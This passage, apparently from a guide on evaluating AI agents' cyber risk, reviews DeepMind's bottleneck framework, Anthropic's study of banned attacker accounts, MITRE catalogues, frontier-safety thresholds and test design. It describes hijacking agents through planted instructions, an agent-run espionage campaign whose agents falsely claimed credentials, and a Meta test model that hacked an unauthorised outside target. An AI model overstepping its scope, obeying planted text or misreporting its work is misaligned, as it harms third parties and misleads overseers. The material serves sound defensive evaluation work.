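"Without the AI" is also ambiguous. Liu and colleagues cite data from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, in which open-source models accounted for about a third of usage in late 2025. An attacker can run some of these models on his own, so he doesn't need to steal an account and no developer can cut him off. A scenario about the company's agent should therefore specify whether its baseline is an attacker with no AI or one with a free model. A free model may add a lot to a novice's skills, but it can't give him the production password.

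Another fault is giving the attacker unlimited skill. For example, a scenario might have him discover an unknown flaw in the web server, avoid every alarm for a month and then use the agent to copy the customer records. The evaluator can check for this fault by removing the agent from the scenario. If the attack still works, the agent contributes little and the scenario belongs in the company's general security plan. The opposite mistake is to call the attacker a novice but have him notice every false report the agent gives him.

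Even a careful scenario can be wrong if its tool list differs from the real deployment. The evaluator should doubt the list if it comes from a design document, names tools but no credentials, or is older than the last software update. Suppose the documents describe the security-testing agent as scan only, but a colleague has left an administrator's key on the machine where it runs. All seven scan-only combinations then allow access to production. The evaluator can catch this by comparing the list with the running agent's settings and the log of its actions.

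Some scenarios name a harm without showing how it could happen. In "An outsider hijacks the scanning agent, leading to the loss of all customer records", the agent can only scan, so it has no way to read the records. Vague links such as "leading to" or "resulting in" often hide this kind of gap. To find it, the evaluator can note the permission each step uses and anyone who must agree to it. If no permission in the inventory allows a step, either the path doesn't exist or the inventory is incomplete, and the evaluator should find out which before discarding the scenario.

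## Finding the attack steps where an agent makes a difference

A sound threat scenario still contains steps where an agent makes little difference. The novice with a stolen account has to buy the login, find the customer database, copy the records and sell them. An agent doesn't help him much with buying the login or selling the records. Finding the database and copying the records might take him weeks by hand, while an agent might need an hour, so a test should concentrate on those two steps.

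Bottleneck analysis is a systematic way to find the attack steps where an agent makes a difference. A bottleneck is a step whose cost or difficulty limits how often attackers try an attack or succeed at it. If an agent greatly reduces that cost or difficulty, the attack may become more common or come within reach of weaker attackers. Speeding up a step that was already easy has little effect.

### Google DeepMind's framework

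At Google DeepMind, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, argue that the main cyber risk from advanced AI is a collapse in the cost of attack stages that used to take a lot of money, time or skill. They compare their method to measuring inflation. Statisticians track the price of a basket of goods, and DeepMind wants to track the price of a basket of typical attacks. The framework has four stages:

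1. Choose a basket of representative attack chains.
2. Find the bottlenecks in each chain.
3. Design tests of how far a model lowers the cost of those bottlenecks.
4. Run the tests and combine the results into a "cost differential score", which is higher for a model that could do more to change the economics of attacks.

For the basket, DeepMind analysed over 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with data on past incidents. Some of the attempts were modest, such as looking up known vulnerabilities or making a fraudulent business email more persuasive. The team then chose seven types of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI:

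- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which overloads a system so that nobody can use it
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept traffic between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a web form
- zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about
- cross-site scripting, which plants code in a web page that other people load

The sources for the basket include data on how known hacking groups used Google's Gemini models. That data leaves out attackers whom Google didn't detect or who used another company's model.

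### What each phase of an attack costs

To find the bottlenecks, DeepMind drew up a list of candidates from incident data and checked it with ten offensive security experts from Google. The experts looked at 13 very damaging attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax data breach. For each phase of the kill chain, they estimated how many days of work and how much money a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat the attack without AI. DeepMind converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 and counted any phase that accounted for at least 10% of the total cost as a bottleneck.

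| Phase | Attacks where it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

Weaponization, or building the malicious code and other tools for the attack, was the most common bottleneck. The $525,000 average for actions on objectives comes almost entirely from one attack, the SolarWinds espionage operation of 2020. Without it, the average is $16,500.

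These shares limit how much AI can save an attacker by improving a single phase. If a phase makes up a share s of the original cost and AI makes it k times cheaper, then

remaining cost = 1 − s + s/k

An agent that is fairly good at every phase can reduce the total cost of an attack more than a model that excels at one. Making weaponization ten times cheaper would leave about 68% of the total cost, on average. Making it a hundred times cheaper would still leave 64%, because the other phases would cost as much as before. Making installation free would leave 97%. An agent that made every phase ten times cheaper would bring the total down to 10%.

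The bottleneck also moves as models improve, so an evaluator has to repeat the analysis. If weaponization became free, for example, reconnaissance would rise from about a fifth of the total cost to nearly a third of what remained. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt as costs change, and plan to keep updating the basket.

The estimates have several weaknesses. Six of the 13 attacks rest on one expert's figures, which a second expert only commented on. The experts also estimated the cost of repeating attacks whose steps they already knew, which probably understates the cost of planning. And the 13 attacks are famous because they did so much damage. An ordinary criminal who buys ready-made malware spends very little on weaponization, so the bottleneck is likely to be a different step.

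The cost estimates in DeepMind's table assume a professional attacker, which is the biggest problem with using them in a threat model. A phase that takes an expert two days may be impossible for a novice at any price he can pay. The novice's bottlenecks are the steps he can't do, and these may have low cost estimates in the table. An evaluator should therefore redo the estimates for the actor in each scenario.

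### From bottlenecks to tests

DeepMind proposes four measures of how far a model lowers the cost of a bottleneck:

- the time it takes to finish the task, compared with a person or ordinary tools
- its success rate
- the skill its user still needs, which testers might judge from how complex the prompts have to be
- whether it can repeat the task against many targets

The team then gave an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished challenges from the testing company Pattern Labs. The model could run up to 30 commands per challenge, and it succeeded if it found a hidden piece of text. It solved 11, including both trivial challenges and four of the eight easy ones, but only four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. The model often got the syntax of a command wrong, fell back on generic strategies, or got stuck trying small variations of the same idea.

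The model solved 40% of the challenges in operational security (avoiding detection and identification), 30% in malware development, 11.11% in information gathering and 6.25% in exploiting vulnerabilities. These percentages match 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16, for a total of 11 of 50. One more success would have doubled the rate for information gathering, so the ranking of the skills isn't very reliable.

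Rodriguez and colleagues still reasonably conclude from it that evaluators concentrate on exploiting vulnerabilities and neglect evasion, which they say matters mainly in late phases such as installation and command and control. The experts gave those two phases the lowest costs, so an evaluator who considered only cost would give evasion low priority, even though an attack can end at a low-cost step if a defender notices it. Evaluators should therefore record the chance of detection at each step as well as the cost.

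The published results also omit the cost differential score. They include success rates and a heat map of potential savings based on those rates, but not the days or dollars the model would save an attacker.

Gemini's score of 11 out of 50 is out of date. Newer models have since taken over AISI's hardened network on their own and solved all of RAND's challenges, though these were different tests, so the results aren't directly comparable with Gemini's. RAND's figures come closer to what DeepMind wanted to measure because they include time and money. The agent cost less than $20 in total, while a day of an expert's work costs about $2,000 at DeepMind's figure of $500,000 a year.

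### Where attackers have used AI

Cost estimates suggest where AI could help attackers most. The largest detailed source of evidence on what attackers do with it is Anthropic's June 2026 study. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, leaving out other accounts banned in that period that lacked enough detail about the attacker's methods. They summarised what each account had done and matched the methods to version 18 of MITRE ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics in that version.

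Most of the accounts used AI to prepare attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used it to develop malware, and 64.7% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which is moving from one compromised machine to others in the same network.

The malware figure fits DeepMind's estimates well, since writing malware is part of weaponization, the most expensive phase on average. But how often attackers use AI for a step doesn't show how much they gain from it. Some of the 560 could have written the same malware themselves or downloaded something similar. An attacker who can't get past the first machine might gain far more from help with lateral movement, even if few people have asked for it.

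The sample also contains only attackers whom Anthropic caught, which could make lateral movement look rarer than it is. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 attackers used Claude for lateral movement, and that Anthropic caught 14% of them and half of the other 800 (both detection rates are invented). Lateral movement would then appear in only 28 of 428 accounts, or 6.5%. Early bans may also stop some attackers before they reach lateral movement. The bias could also go the other way, because a live intrusion may leave more detail behind and so be more likely to qualify for the study.

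The data doesn't include attackers who used other companies' models or ran a model on their own computers. The study is therefore good evidence that attackers use AI for a particular step, but weak evidence of how common that use is among attackers in general.

### How Anthropic scored the attackers

Anthropic gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES, from 0 to 100. The score adds together the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. Traditional risk equations instead multiply threat, vulnerability and impact.

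Guru and colleagues chose addition because a single zero makes a whole product zero. In one of their examples, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. He has no harmful intent, so a multiplied score would be zero even though the exploit is dangerous. In another example, a criminal develops working malware but there is no sign yet that he has used it. Because the impact is zero, multiplying would give him a score of zero when Anthropic most wants to catch him.

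This is a good reason if the purpose is to decide which accounts to investigate. But very different cases can get the same score. In an invented example with three equally weighted parts, an accidental inventor who scores 0, 90 and 60 averages 50, and so does a criminal who scores 50 on each. Guru and colleagues accept that the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. A score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% chance of harm, or twice the risk of a score of 30.

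The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832 accounts. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk actor. It could be a useful warning sign, but the gap may come partly from how the score is calculated. The score includes impact, and someone who moves through a victim's network has probably already done some damage. According to the study, lateral movement is also among the activities with the highest risk weight in the scoring. A fairer test would remove everything related to lateral movement from the score and compare the accounts again.

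Guru and colleagues ran this kind of test for technical skill. They removed skill from the score and found that it correlated only weakly with the rest (r = 0.28), accounting for roughly 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an actor used correlated about as weakly (r = 0.27). According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

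The correlation doesn't establish that AI has made novices as dangerous as experts, because the score also counts the model's contribution. A novice who gets everything from Claude scores high on that part, while an expert who needs little help may score low and still do more harm. Highly skilled attackers may also be better at avoiding detection, and a sample without them would understate the link between skill and risk.

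The study's evidence of a trend needs similar care. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, but Guru and colleagues say better detection may have contributed to the rise. Over the same period, AI-assisted account discovery, which attackers usually do once they are inside a network, rose by 8.9%, and AI-assisted phishing fell by 8.6%. These changes are consistent with attackers using AI deeper inside networks.

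Anthropic chose the accounts, matched them to techniques, designed the score and published the results. It also shared some of the results with Verizon for an annual report on data breaches, but sharing them isn't an independent check of the scoring. The basic counts are more trustworthy than the risk scores because they depend on fewer of Anthropic's choices. Another AI company could provide a useful check by applying the same method to its own banned accounts.

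### Why counting techniques missed the most dangerous actor

The GTG-1002 espionage group received the maximum score of 100, but the number of techniques it used wouldn't have singled it out. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, while the median account used 16 techniques and several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

A count of the techniques in an attack leaves out how the attacker connects them. Suppose two attackers each scan a network, steal a password, move to a second machine and copy some files. One asks a chat model for a script at each step, runs it himself and comes back the next day with the error message. The other gives the whole job to an agent, which finishes overnight and starts on another company. Both use the same four techniques, but the second attacker can reach many more victims.

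DeepMind's cost estimates have a related gap. They divide all of the cost among the seven phases, with no separate entry for the work of linking them, such as reading one step's results and deciding what to do next. GTG-1002's harness saved the most human effort on this work. DeepMind's tests do include simulated networks where a model has to combine several skills, and these could reveal an ability that separate tests of each phase would miss.

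Guru and colleagues matched all 13,873 observations to ATT&CK, but they found no entry for an agent that runs a whole attack, changes its approach based on what it finds, or acts without human intervention. They want MITRE to add categories that span the existing techniques, and Anthropic says it is discussing this with MITRE.

The techniques could arguably stay as they are. ATT&CK helps defenders recognise what happens on their systems, and a stolen password may look the same in the logs whether a person or an agent uses it. Defenders can sometimes see how fast an attack moves, but they usually can't see who decided on the next step. Orchestration might therefore work better as a label for a whole campaign than as another technique. Either way, threat modellers need to record it, because it affects how many attacks one person can run.

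### What MITRE has changed

MITRE released version 19 of ATT&CK on April 28, 2026, five weeks before Anthropic published the study. It split Defense Evasion, bringing the number of tactics for company networks to 15, so the study's "all 14 tactics" refers to the previous version. The split affects one of the study's main findings, that Defense Evasion was the largest category and appeared in 84.4% of accounts. Anyone who wants to compare those accounts with newer data will have to reclassify the Defense Evasion observations.

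Version 19 also added the techniques "Query Public AI Services" and "Generate Content", which the security company SCYTHE says reflect attackers' use of AI in documented operations. In October, version 20 added what MITRE calls "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques". *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, Rees's study aid for security students, lists direct and indirect prompt injection among the new entries.

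With these additions, ATT&CK can describe much of the earlier scenario in which an outsider hijacks the security-testing agent. The message in the support form is indirect prompt injection, the new administrator account falls under Create Account, and the outsider's login falls under Valid Accounts. However, the changes may not meet Anthropic's main complaint. Each AI technique named here describes one act within an attack, and MITRE's summary of version 20 doesn't mention orchestration. ATT&CK has entries for GTG-1002 and the AI-assisted breach in Mexico, but a campaign entry describes a single operation, and analysts can't use it to label others.

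MITRE keeps a separate catalogue, ATLAS, of techniques "targeting AI-enabled systems". Its October 2025 update added several that apply to agents, including stealing credentials from an agent's configuration, discovering which tools it has, and "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation". The last applies to the sales assistant that forwards contracts to a stranger. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists a later addition, "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool", which belongs in any threat model where staff can install tools from outside the company. MITRE (2026) has moved ATLAS to monthly releases, so the version number matters even more for ATLAS than for ATT&CK.

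ATLAS mainly helps with hijacking, where the agent is the target. In misuse, the victim may not use AI at all, so ATT&CK is usually the better fit. For both, the evaluator can make up for the missing entries by adding three notes to each step: who chose it, who carried it out, and how soon the next step followed. For GTG-1002, these notes would show agents doing hours of work between short human approvals, which the list of 30 techniques doesn't show.

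Both catalogues describe what adversaries do, so neither is designed for scope violations. Bottleneck analysis doesn't apply either, since there is no attacker who could save money or effort. The evaluator has to find the step where the agent first goes beyond its task and check which permission allows that step.

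## Choosing which threat scenarios an evaluation must cover

For the security-testing agent alone, fifteen combinations of permissions, autonomy and people remained, and each can produce several scenarios. Few evaluators can test them all. Large AI developers face the same problem, and their published commitments are a sensible place to start.

### What developers have committed to watch for

Many developers publish a frontier AI framework, which sets out the severe risks they test for and what they will do if a model becomes too capable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a framework. Most use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or restrict a model.

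The Frontier Model Forum also describes other types of threshold. A threshold on computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A threshold on risk is the most direct, but nobody can estimate risk reliably. With an outcome threshold, the developer names a specific disaster and assesses how much a model would contribute to it.

The Forum quoted the cyber thresholds of six members as of January 2026, and most of the six have published new versions since. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April and kept the same cyber threshold. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced an earlier document and changed all three of its cyber outcomes. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) came out in February, so the wording the Forum quoted may no longer be exact. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. The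 Forum's wording for OpenAI comes from version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*.

| Developer | What crosses the cyber threshold | Source of wording |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Material help that lets a moderately skilled person discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | Frontier Model Forum, as of January 2026 |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in its main policy | Anthropic, July 2026 |
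| Google DeepMind | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Google, April 2026 |
| Meta | A substantial contribution to network intrusions, attacks through unknown flaws, or mass fraud, causing large-scale casualties or significant financial loss | Meta, version 2 |
| Microsoft | High: meaningful uplift to low-to-medium skilled attackers in highly disruptive attacks. Critical: the same for low-skilled attackers exploiting major vulnerabilities, or new strategies that let experts attack hardened targets | Frontier Model Forum, as of January 2026 |
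| OpenAI | High: automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Critical: does either without human help against hardened targets, at a much higher level | Frontier Model Forum, as of January 2026 |

The Anthropic row is easy to misread because the company assesses cyber risk under a different document from its main policy. The thresholds that the Forum quoted, which were current in January, included an Anthropic one for models that significantly enhance or automate destructive cyberattacks. The table in the current main policy has four thresholds, two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI and one for automated research. Cyber offence is covered in Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company published to meet a legal requirement and which sorts capabilities into tiers.

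Crossing a threshold has different consequences at different companies. OpenAI won't deploy a model at its High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Meta's earlier *Frontier AI Framework* said that the company "will stop development" if a model reached a critical risk that it couldn't mitigate. The new version, which Meta calls "significantly updated and more rigorous", drops the phrase "will stop development" and allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

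Google's framework now includes a lower "tracked" level for chemical and biological weapons and another for models that could undermine human control. It has no such level for cyber, so it sets no response for a model that enables significant but not severe cyberattacks.

### Two recurring dangers and some undefined words

Two dangers recur in these frameworks: a model could greatly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or an AI system could carry out a whole attack without human help. According to the Frontier Model Forum, nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major marker.

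The thresholds require uplift to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but nobody has defined these words, and the Forum acknowledges that developers have to use their own judgement about what they mean. One developer might call the 18-point gain for novices in RAND's trial significant because there are so many novices, while another might dismiss it because the margin of error was so wide.

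The baseline matters just as much. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, while Amazon counts only the help a model gives "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Suppose 5% of novices can complete an attack without AI, 40% can with a free model and 45% can with a new one. The new model's uplift is 40 percentage points by Google's baseline but only 5 by Amazon's, if the free model counts as a publicly available tool. Google considers other public models later, when it decides whether the risk remaining after its safeguards is acceptable.

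The definition of a well-defended target is equally unclear. OpenAI's High level refers to "reasonably hardened" targets and its Critical level to "hardened" ones. The Forum finds limited consensus on what good security practice is. Meta used to specify a company network with best-practice protection, such as fully patched software and multi-factor login, but its new wording requires only security that is "typical for that class of environment". This makes the target easier to attack, since a typical hospital is probably less secure than one that follows best practice, but the attack must now also cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

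Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), an outside review, criticised a framework whose High and Critical levels match OpenAI's because its indicators were mostly qualitative and not clearly mapped to specific tests. An evaluator can fix this by choosing definitions before seeing any results. For example, "significant" could mean that the agent at least doubles the share of novices who finish within eight hours. "Well-defended" could mean that the software is fully patched, every login needs a second factor, and a security team responds to alarms within 30 minutes. Others may disagree with these definitions, but they can see what the result means.

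### What the thresholds leave thin

Skilled groups get little attention. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception, covering well-resourced experts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also includes attacks whose potential impact AI significantly increases, which could include attacks by skilled groups. Meta says that its scenarios distinguish high-skill from low-skill attackers, but its published cyber scenarios don't mention the attacker's skill.

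The GTG-1002 espionage campaign fits neither of the two recurring dangers well, because its operators were apparently not novices and still approved each new stage. The AI mostly saved them labour.

None of the quoted thresholds mentions the hijacking of a trusted agent. They measure what a model can do for an attacker who controls it. Hijacking depends more on how easily planted text can change the model's behaviour and on what its owner allows it to do, so a model well below every threshold could still be hijacked into sending a company's contracts to an outsider.

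Scope violations during authorised work are also mostly missing. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) describes an incident that the company disclosed in August. Meta was testing its Muse Spark 1.1 model on a capture-the-flag exercise, but a misconfiguration gave the model access to the public internet, and it hacked a real outside organisation that the testers had not authorised as a target.

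The closest thresholds concern loss of control and are set much higher. Anthropic's covers AI capable of sabotage that would substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Meta's covers losing the ability to evaluate AI before deployment or monitor it in operation. An agent that crashes a supplier's payment server overnight would meet neither threshold.

The frameworks also barely cover agents that act together. The Forum warns that autonomous systems could attack many targets at once, and Meta gives the example of AI that manages tens of thousands of fake accounts. Both examples concern the number of attacks or accounts, not cooperation between agents. Testing one agent at a time wouldn't reveal what several could do by exchanging messages, sharing stolen credentials or taking over each other's unfinished work.

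Some of these gaps are deliberate. Meta seeks to include a risk only if it meets four criteria:

- plausible: Meta can identify how it would happen and simulate it
- catastrophic: the harm is large, devastating and potentially irreversible
- net new: nobody can currently achieve it without general-purpose AI
- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once or can't undo it

A company that loses its backups may go bankrupt, but that isn't a catastrophe by this definition. The criteria also favour risks that are easy to simulate. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes a similar division at OpenAI between tracked categories, such as cybersecurity, and research categories, which lack good enough tests. These frameworks give a developer a reasonable way to decide on a release. A company that runs its own agent needs a longer list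 of scenarios, because many of the losses it should worry about are too small for any of these frameworks to cover.

### Eight families of scenarios

The table below covers the developers' concerns and the gaps. It rates autonomy on the earlier scale, from level 0, where a person carries out every action, to level 4, where the agent also chooses its own tasks.

| Family | Permissions to set | Autonomy | People | Observation that counts |
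|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice uplift | The tools a member of the public could get | Level 3 | Novices with and without the agent, and no expert helper | More novices complete the attack with the agent, by a margin chosen beforehand |
| Scaling by a skilled group | The attackers' own harness and tools, with many targets | Level 2, many copies | A few experts who approve each stage | Successful intrusions per hour of expert work rise by a chosen multiple |
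| Autonomous intrusion into a defended network | Hacking tools, but no login to the network | Level 3, no hints | Defenders on duty | The agent reaches the agreed goal before the defenders shut it out |
| Discovery and exploitation of unknown vulnerabilities | A private copy of current software | Level 3 | An expert who checks each claim | The expert reproduces a working exploit for a flaw nobody had reported |
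| Fraud and social engineering | Test accounts for email, chat or calls | Level 3, many copies | Volunteers who don't know which messages are tests | More volunteers give up a test password or test money than with human fraudsters |
| Hijacking of a privileged agent | Exactly those of the real deployment, with fake data | As deployed | An honest operator, and an outsider who can keep revising the planted text | A marked record reaches the outsider, or the agent makes a change he asked for |
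| Scope violation in legitimate security work | Valid credentials, with simulated systems outside the scope also in reach | Level 3, overnight | An honest expert and nobody hostile | The agent changes or probes anything outside the approved list |
| Coordination among agents | Different tools for each agent, and a way to exchange messages | Level 3 or 4 | An approver who sees each agent's requests separately | The group does something that no member's permissions allow |

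Each observation should be something the evaluator can check directly on the systems. An agent's own report isn't enough, since GTG-1002's agents claimed to have credentials that didn't work. An observation can also be too narrow. If the test for hijacking counts only records that reach the outsider, it misses an agent that follows the outsider's instructions and deletes the records instead.

Some scenarios belong to more than one family. For example, a skilled group might hijack a company's security agent and use its credentials to enter a defended network. The evaluator can classify such a scenario by the step least certain to work and assume for the test that the other steps succeed.

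### A rule for a limited budget

A test is worth paying for only if its result could change what somebody does. Suppose the company is deciding whether to let its sales assistant send mail unsupervised, which would save $100,000 a year. If outsiders can hijack the assistant, the company expects to lose $400,000 a year. It thinks there is a 30% chance that they can. (All of these figures are invented.) The expected result of going ahead is then

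$100,000 − 0.3 × $400,000 = −$20,000

so without a test, the company would keep a person in charge of outgoing mail. A perfectly reliable test would let it go ahead in the 70% of cases where the assistant is safe. The test is therefore worth up to 0.7 × $100,000, or $70,000 for the first year.

The same test can be worth much less:

- If the chance of hijacking is 1%, the company would go ahead anyway, and the test is worth at most $3,000.
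- If the chance is 99%, the company would almost certainly be right to refuse, and the test is worth at most $1,000.
- If hijacking would cost only $50,000 a year, going ahead pays even if hijacking works, so the test is worth nothing.
- If the managers have decided to go ahead whatever happens, the test is worth nothing either.

Evaluators rarely have figures this good, but they can use a rougher rule with the same logic:

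priority = severity × plausibility × uncertainty × decision

The first three are scores from 1 to 3. "Uncertainty" means how much doubt a feasible test could remove, so a question scores 1 if no test can settle it. "Decision" is 1 if some possible result would change a decision and 0 otherwise. If two scenarios tie, the evaluator runs the cheaper test first.

This rule multiplies its parts, so a zero in any part removes the scenario from the evaluation. Anthropic's risk score for attackers adds its parts instead. This rule's score ranks scenarios by how much they need testing, not by how dangerous they are, so a scenario that scores zero may still need a safeguard.

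Under this rule, a manager who would rather not know the answer can avoid a test by claiming that the decision is already final, so somebody other than the agent's owner should set the score that depends on that claim. The rule can also postpone testing for a rare disaster forever. A scenario with the highest severity and uncertainty but the lowest plausibility scores 9 out of 27, and other scenarios may always score higher. Reserving a fixed part of the budget for such cases, perhaps one test in five, would help.

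### Two deployments compared

The company's security-testing agent has production credentials and needs approval for each target. The company is deciding whether to let it run unattended overnight. An AI developer is deciding whether to release a new model to everyone, to vetted customers only, or not at all. The scores below are illustrative.

| Family | Company's security-testing agent | Developer's new model |
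|---|---|---|
| Novice uplift | 0 | 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 |
| Scaling by a skilled group | 0 | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 |
| Autonomous intrusion | 0 | 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 |
| Unknown vulnerabilities | 0 | 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 |
| Fraud and social engineering | 0 | 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 |
| Hijacking | 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 |
| Scope violation | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 |
| Coordination among agents | 0 | 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 |

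Six families of threat scenarios score zero for the company because no result would change its decision. The company will protect the agent's account with a second login check no matter how much a novice could do with the agent. A skilled group would bring its own tools. The agent's job is to break in, and the company will patch any flaw the agent finds. The agent can't send messages to people, and there is only one agent.

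That leaves hijacking and scope violation, which the developers' thresholds mostly don't cover. If a test shows the agent obeying planted text or scanning a supplier's server, the company can keep a person on duty or take away the agent's credentials. A company that copied the developers' list would spend its whole budget on scenario families that score zero here.

Every family of scenarios could affect the developer's release decision. Scaling by a skilled group comes first because GTG-1002 showed that it happens and no study has measured how many more attacks AI allows such a group to run. The developer could hire professional testers in place of real spies and count how many simulated networks they enter per day with and without the model.

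Four families tie at 18, so the choice between them depends on cost. A test of novice uplift needs many human participants, as RAND's trial did. A test of autonomous intrusion is probably cheaper, even if the developer has to pay defenders to watch the network.

The scores depend on the current deployment. If the company adds a second agent to fix the flaws that the first one finds, the two will exchange messages, so coordination will no longer score zero.

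### Astra and the Critical threshold

In August 2026, OpenAI had to judge whether a new model, Astra, might have reached its Critical cyber level. It had classified earlier systems at High but none at Critical (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*). Its models had been improving quickly. *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (Axios, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach its High level.

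On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. It based this conclusion on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments, and said it was publishing the finding for transparency. Such doubt is worth taking seriously because a company that waited for proof might continue developing a Critical model without the safeguards its own framework requires.

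A Critical rating wouldn't necessarily stop OpenAI from releasing a model. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and advises the company's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

A developer can also limit a release to certain users, such as vetted security professionals. This would keep a dangerous model from most novices, but the professionals' agents may hold valid credentials for important networks. The developer would therefore still need to test for hijacking and scope violations, which neither of OpenAI's cyber thresholds covers.

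## Designing the tests and reading their results

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, as the company's first model to reach the Critical cyber level. The rating doesn't cover scope violations, which need a different kind of test. Evaluators should choose each test based on the claim it has to support.

### What each kind of test can support

| Kind of test | What the testers do | What a result can support | What it leaves open |
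|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Ask about security and mark the answers | The model knows the facts | Whether it can use them |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | Have it break into one prepared system to find a hidden text | It has a particular skill | Whether it can link skills into an attack |
| Real-vulnerability benchmarks | Have it exploit genuine flaws in real software | Its skill extends to software people use | Whether it could reach that software inside a company |
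| Cyber ranges | Let it attack a simulated network from start to finish | It can complete an attack on a network like that one | Whether it could do so against defenders the range lacks |
| Trials with people | Compare people with and without the agent | The agent helps people like the participants | How it would help other kinds of attacker |
| Planted-instruction tests | Hide instructions in content the agent reads | How often those instructions hijack it | Whether it resists an attacker who adapts |
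| Scope tests | Give it an honest task with forbidden targets in reach | How often it oversteps in such situations | How often it oversteps in ordinary work |

Knowledge questions take little effort to run and are mostly useful for ruling out a capability. A model that can't explain how servers store passwords probably won't be able to break into one. Correct answers are weaker evidence that a model can, because many people could pass a written security exam and still fail to break into a server.

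Capture-the-flag tasks test real skills, but usually one at a time. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, lists their weaknesses as a lack of realism, limited complexity and poor representation of defensive monitoring. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, but took over a whole simulated network in only three of ten attempts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a similar gap for the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which matches Claude Opus 4.6 on single tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks.

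Benchmarks of real vulnerabilities differ in how much information they give the model. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model is given each flaw and has to build an exploit for it, so a high score isn't evidence that the model can find flaws. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite tests discovery better because it uses current, off-the-shelf products with no planted vulnerabilities and gives the model no route to follow.

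How a test awards points also affects what its score means. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. The benchmark gives credit for early milestones, such as making the program crash, so this score doesn't mean that Kimi K3 built working exploits for a third of the flaws. It did not reach the last milestone, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it in 20 on average.

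Only trials with people, like RAND's, measure uplift directly, and only planted-instruction tests measure how often outsiders can hijack an agent. A model's score on the other tests can't replace either measurement.

### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

The Last Ones, an AISI cyber range, has four subnets and about 20 machines. The 32-step attack runs from first exploring the network to taking full control of it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Models start with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether they can break in.

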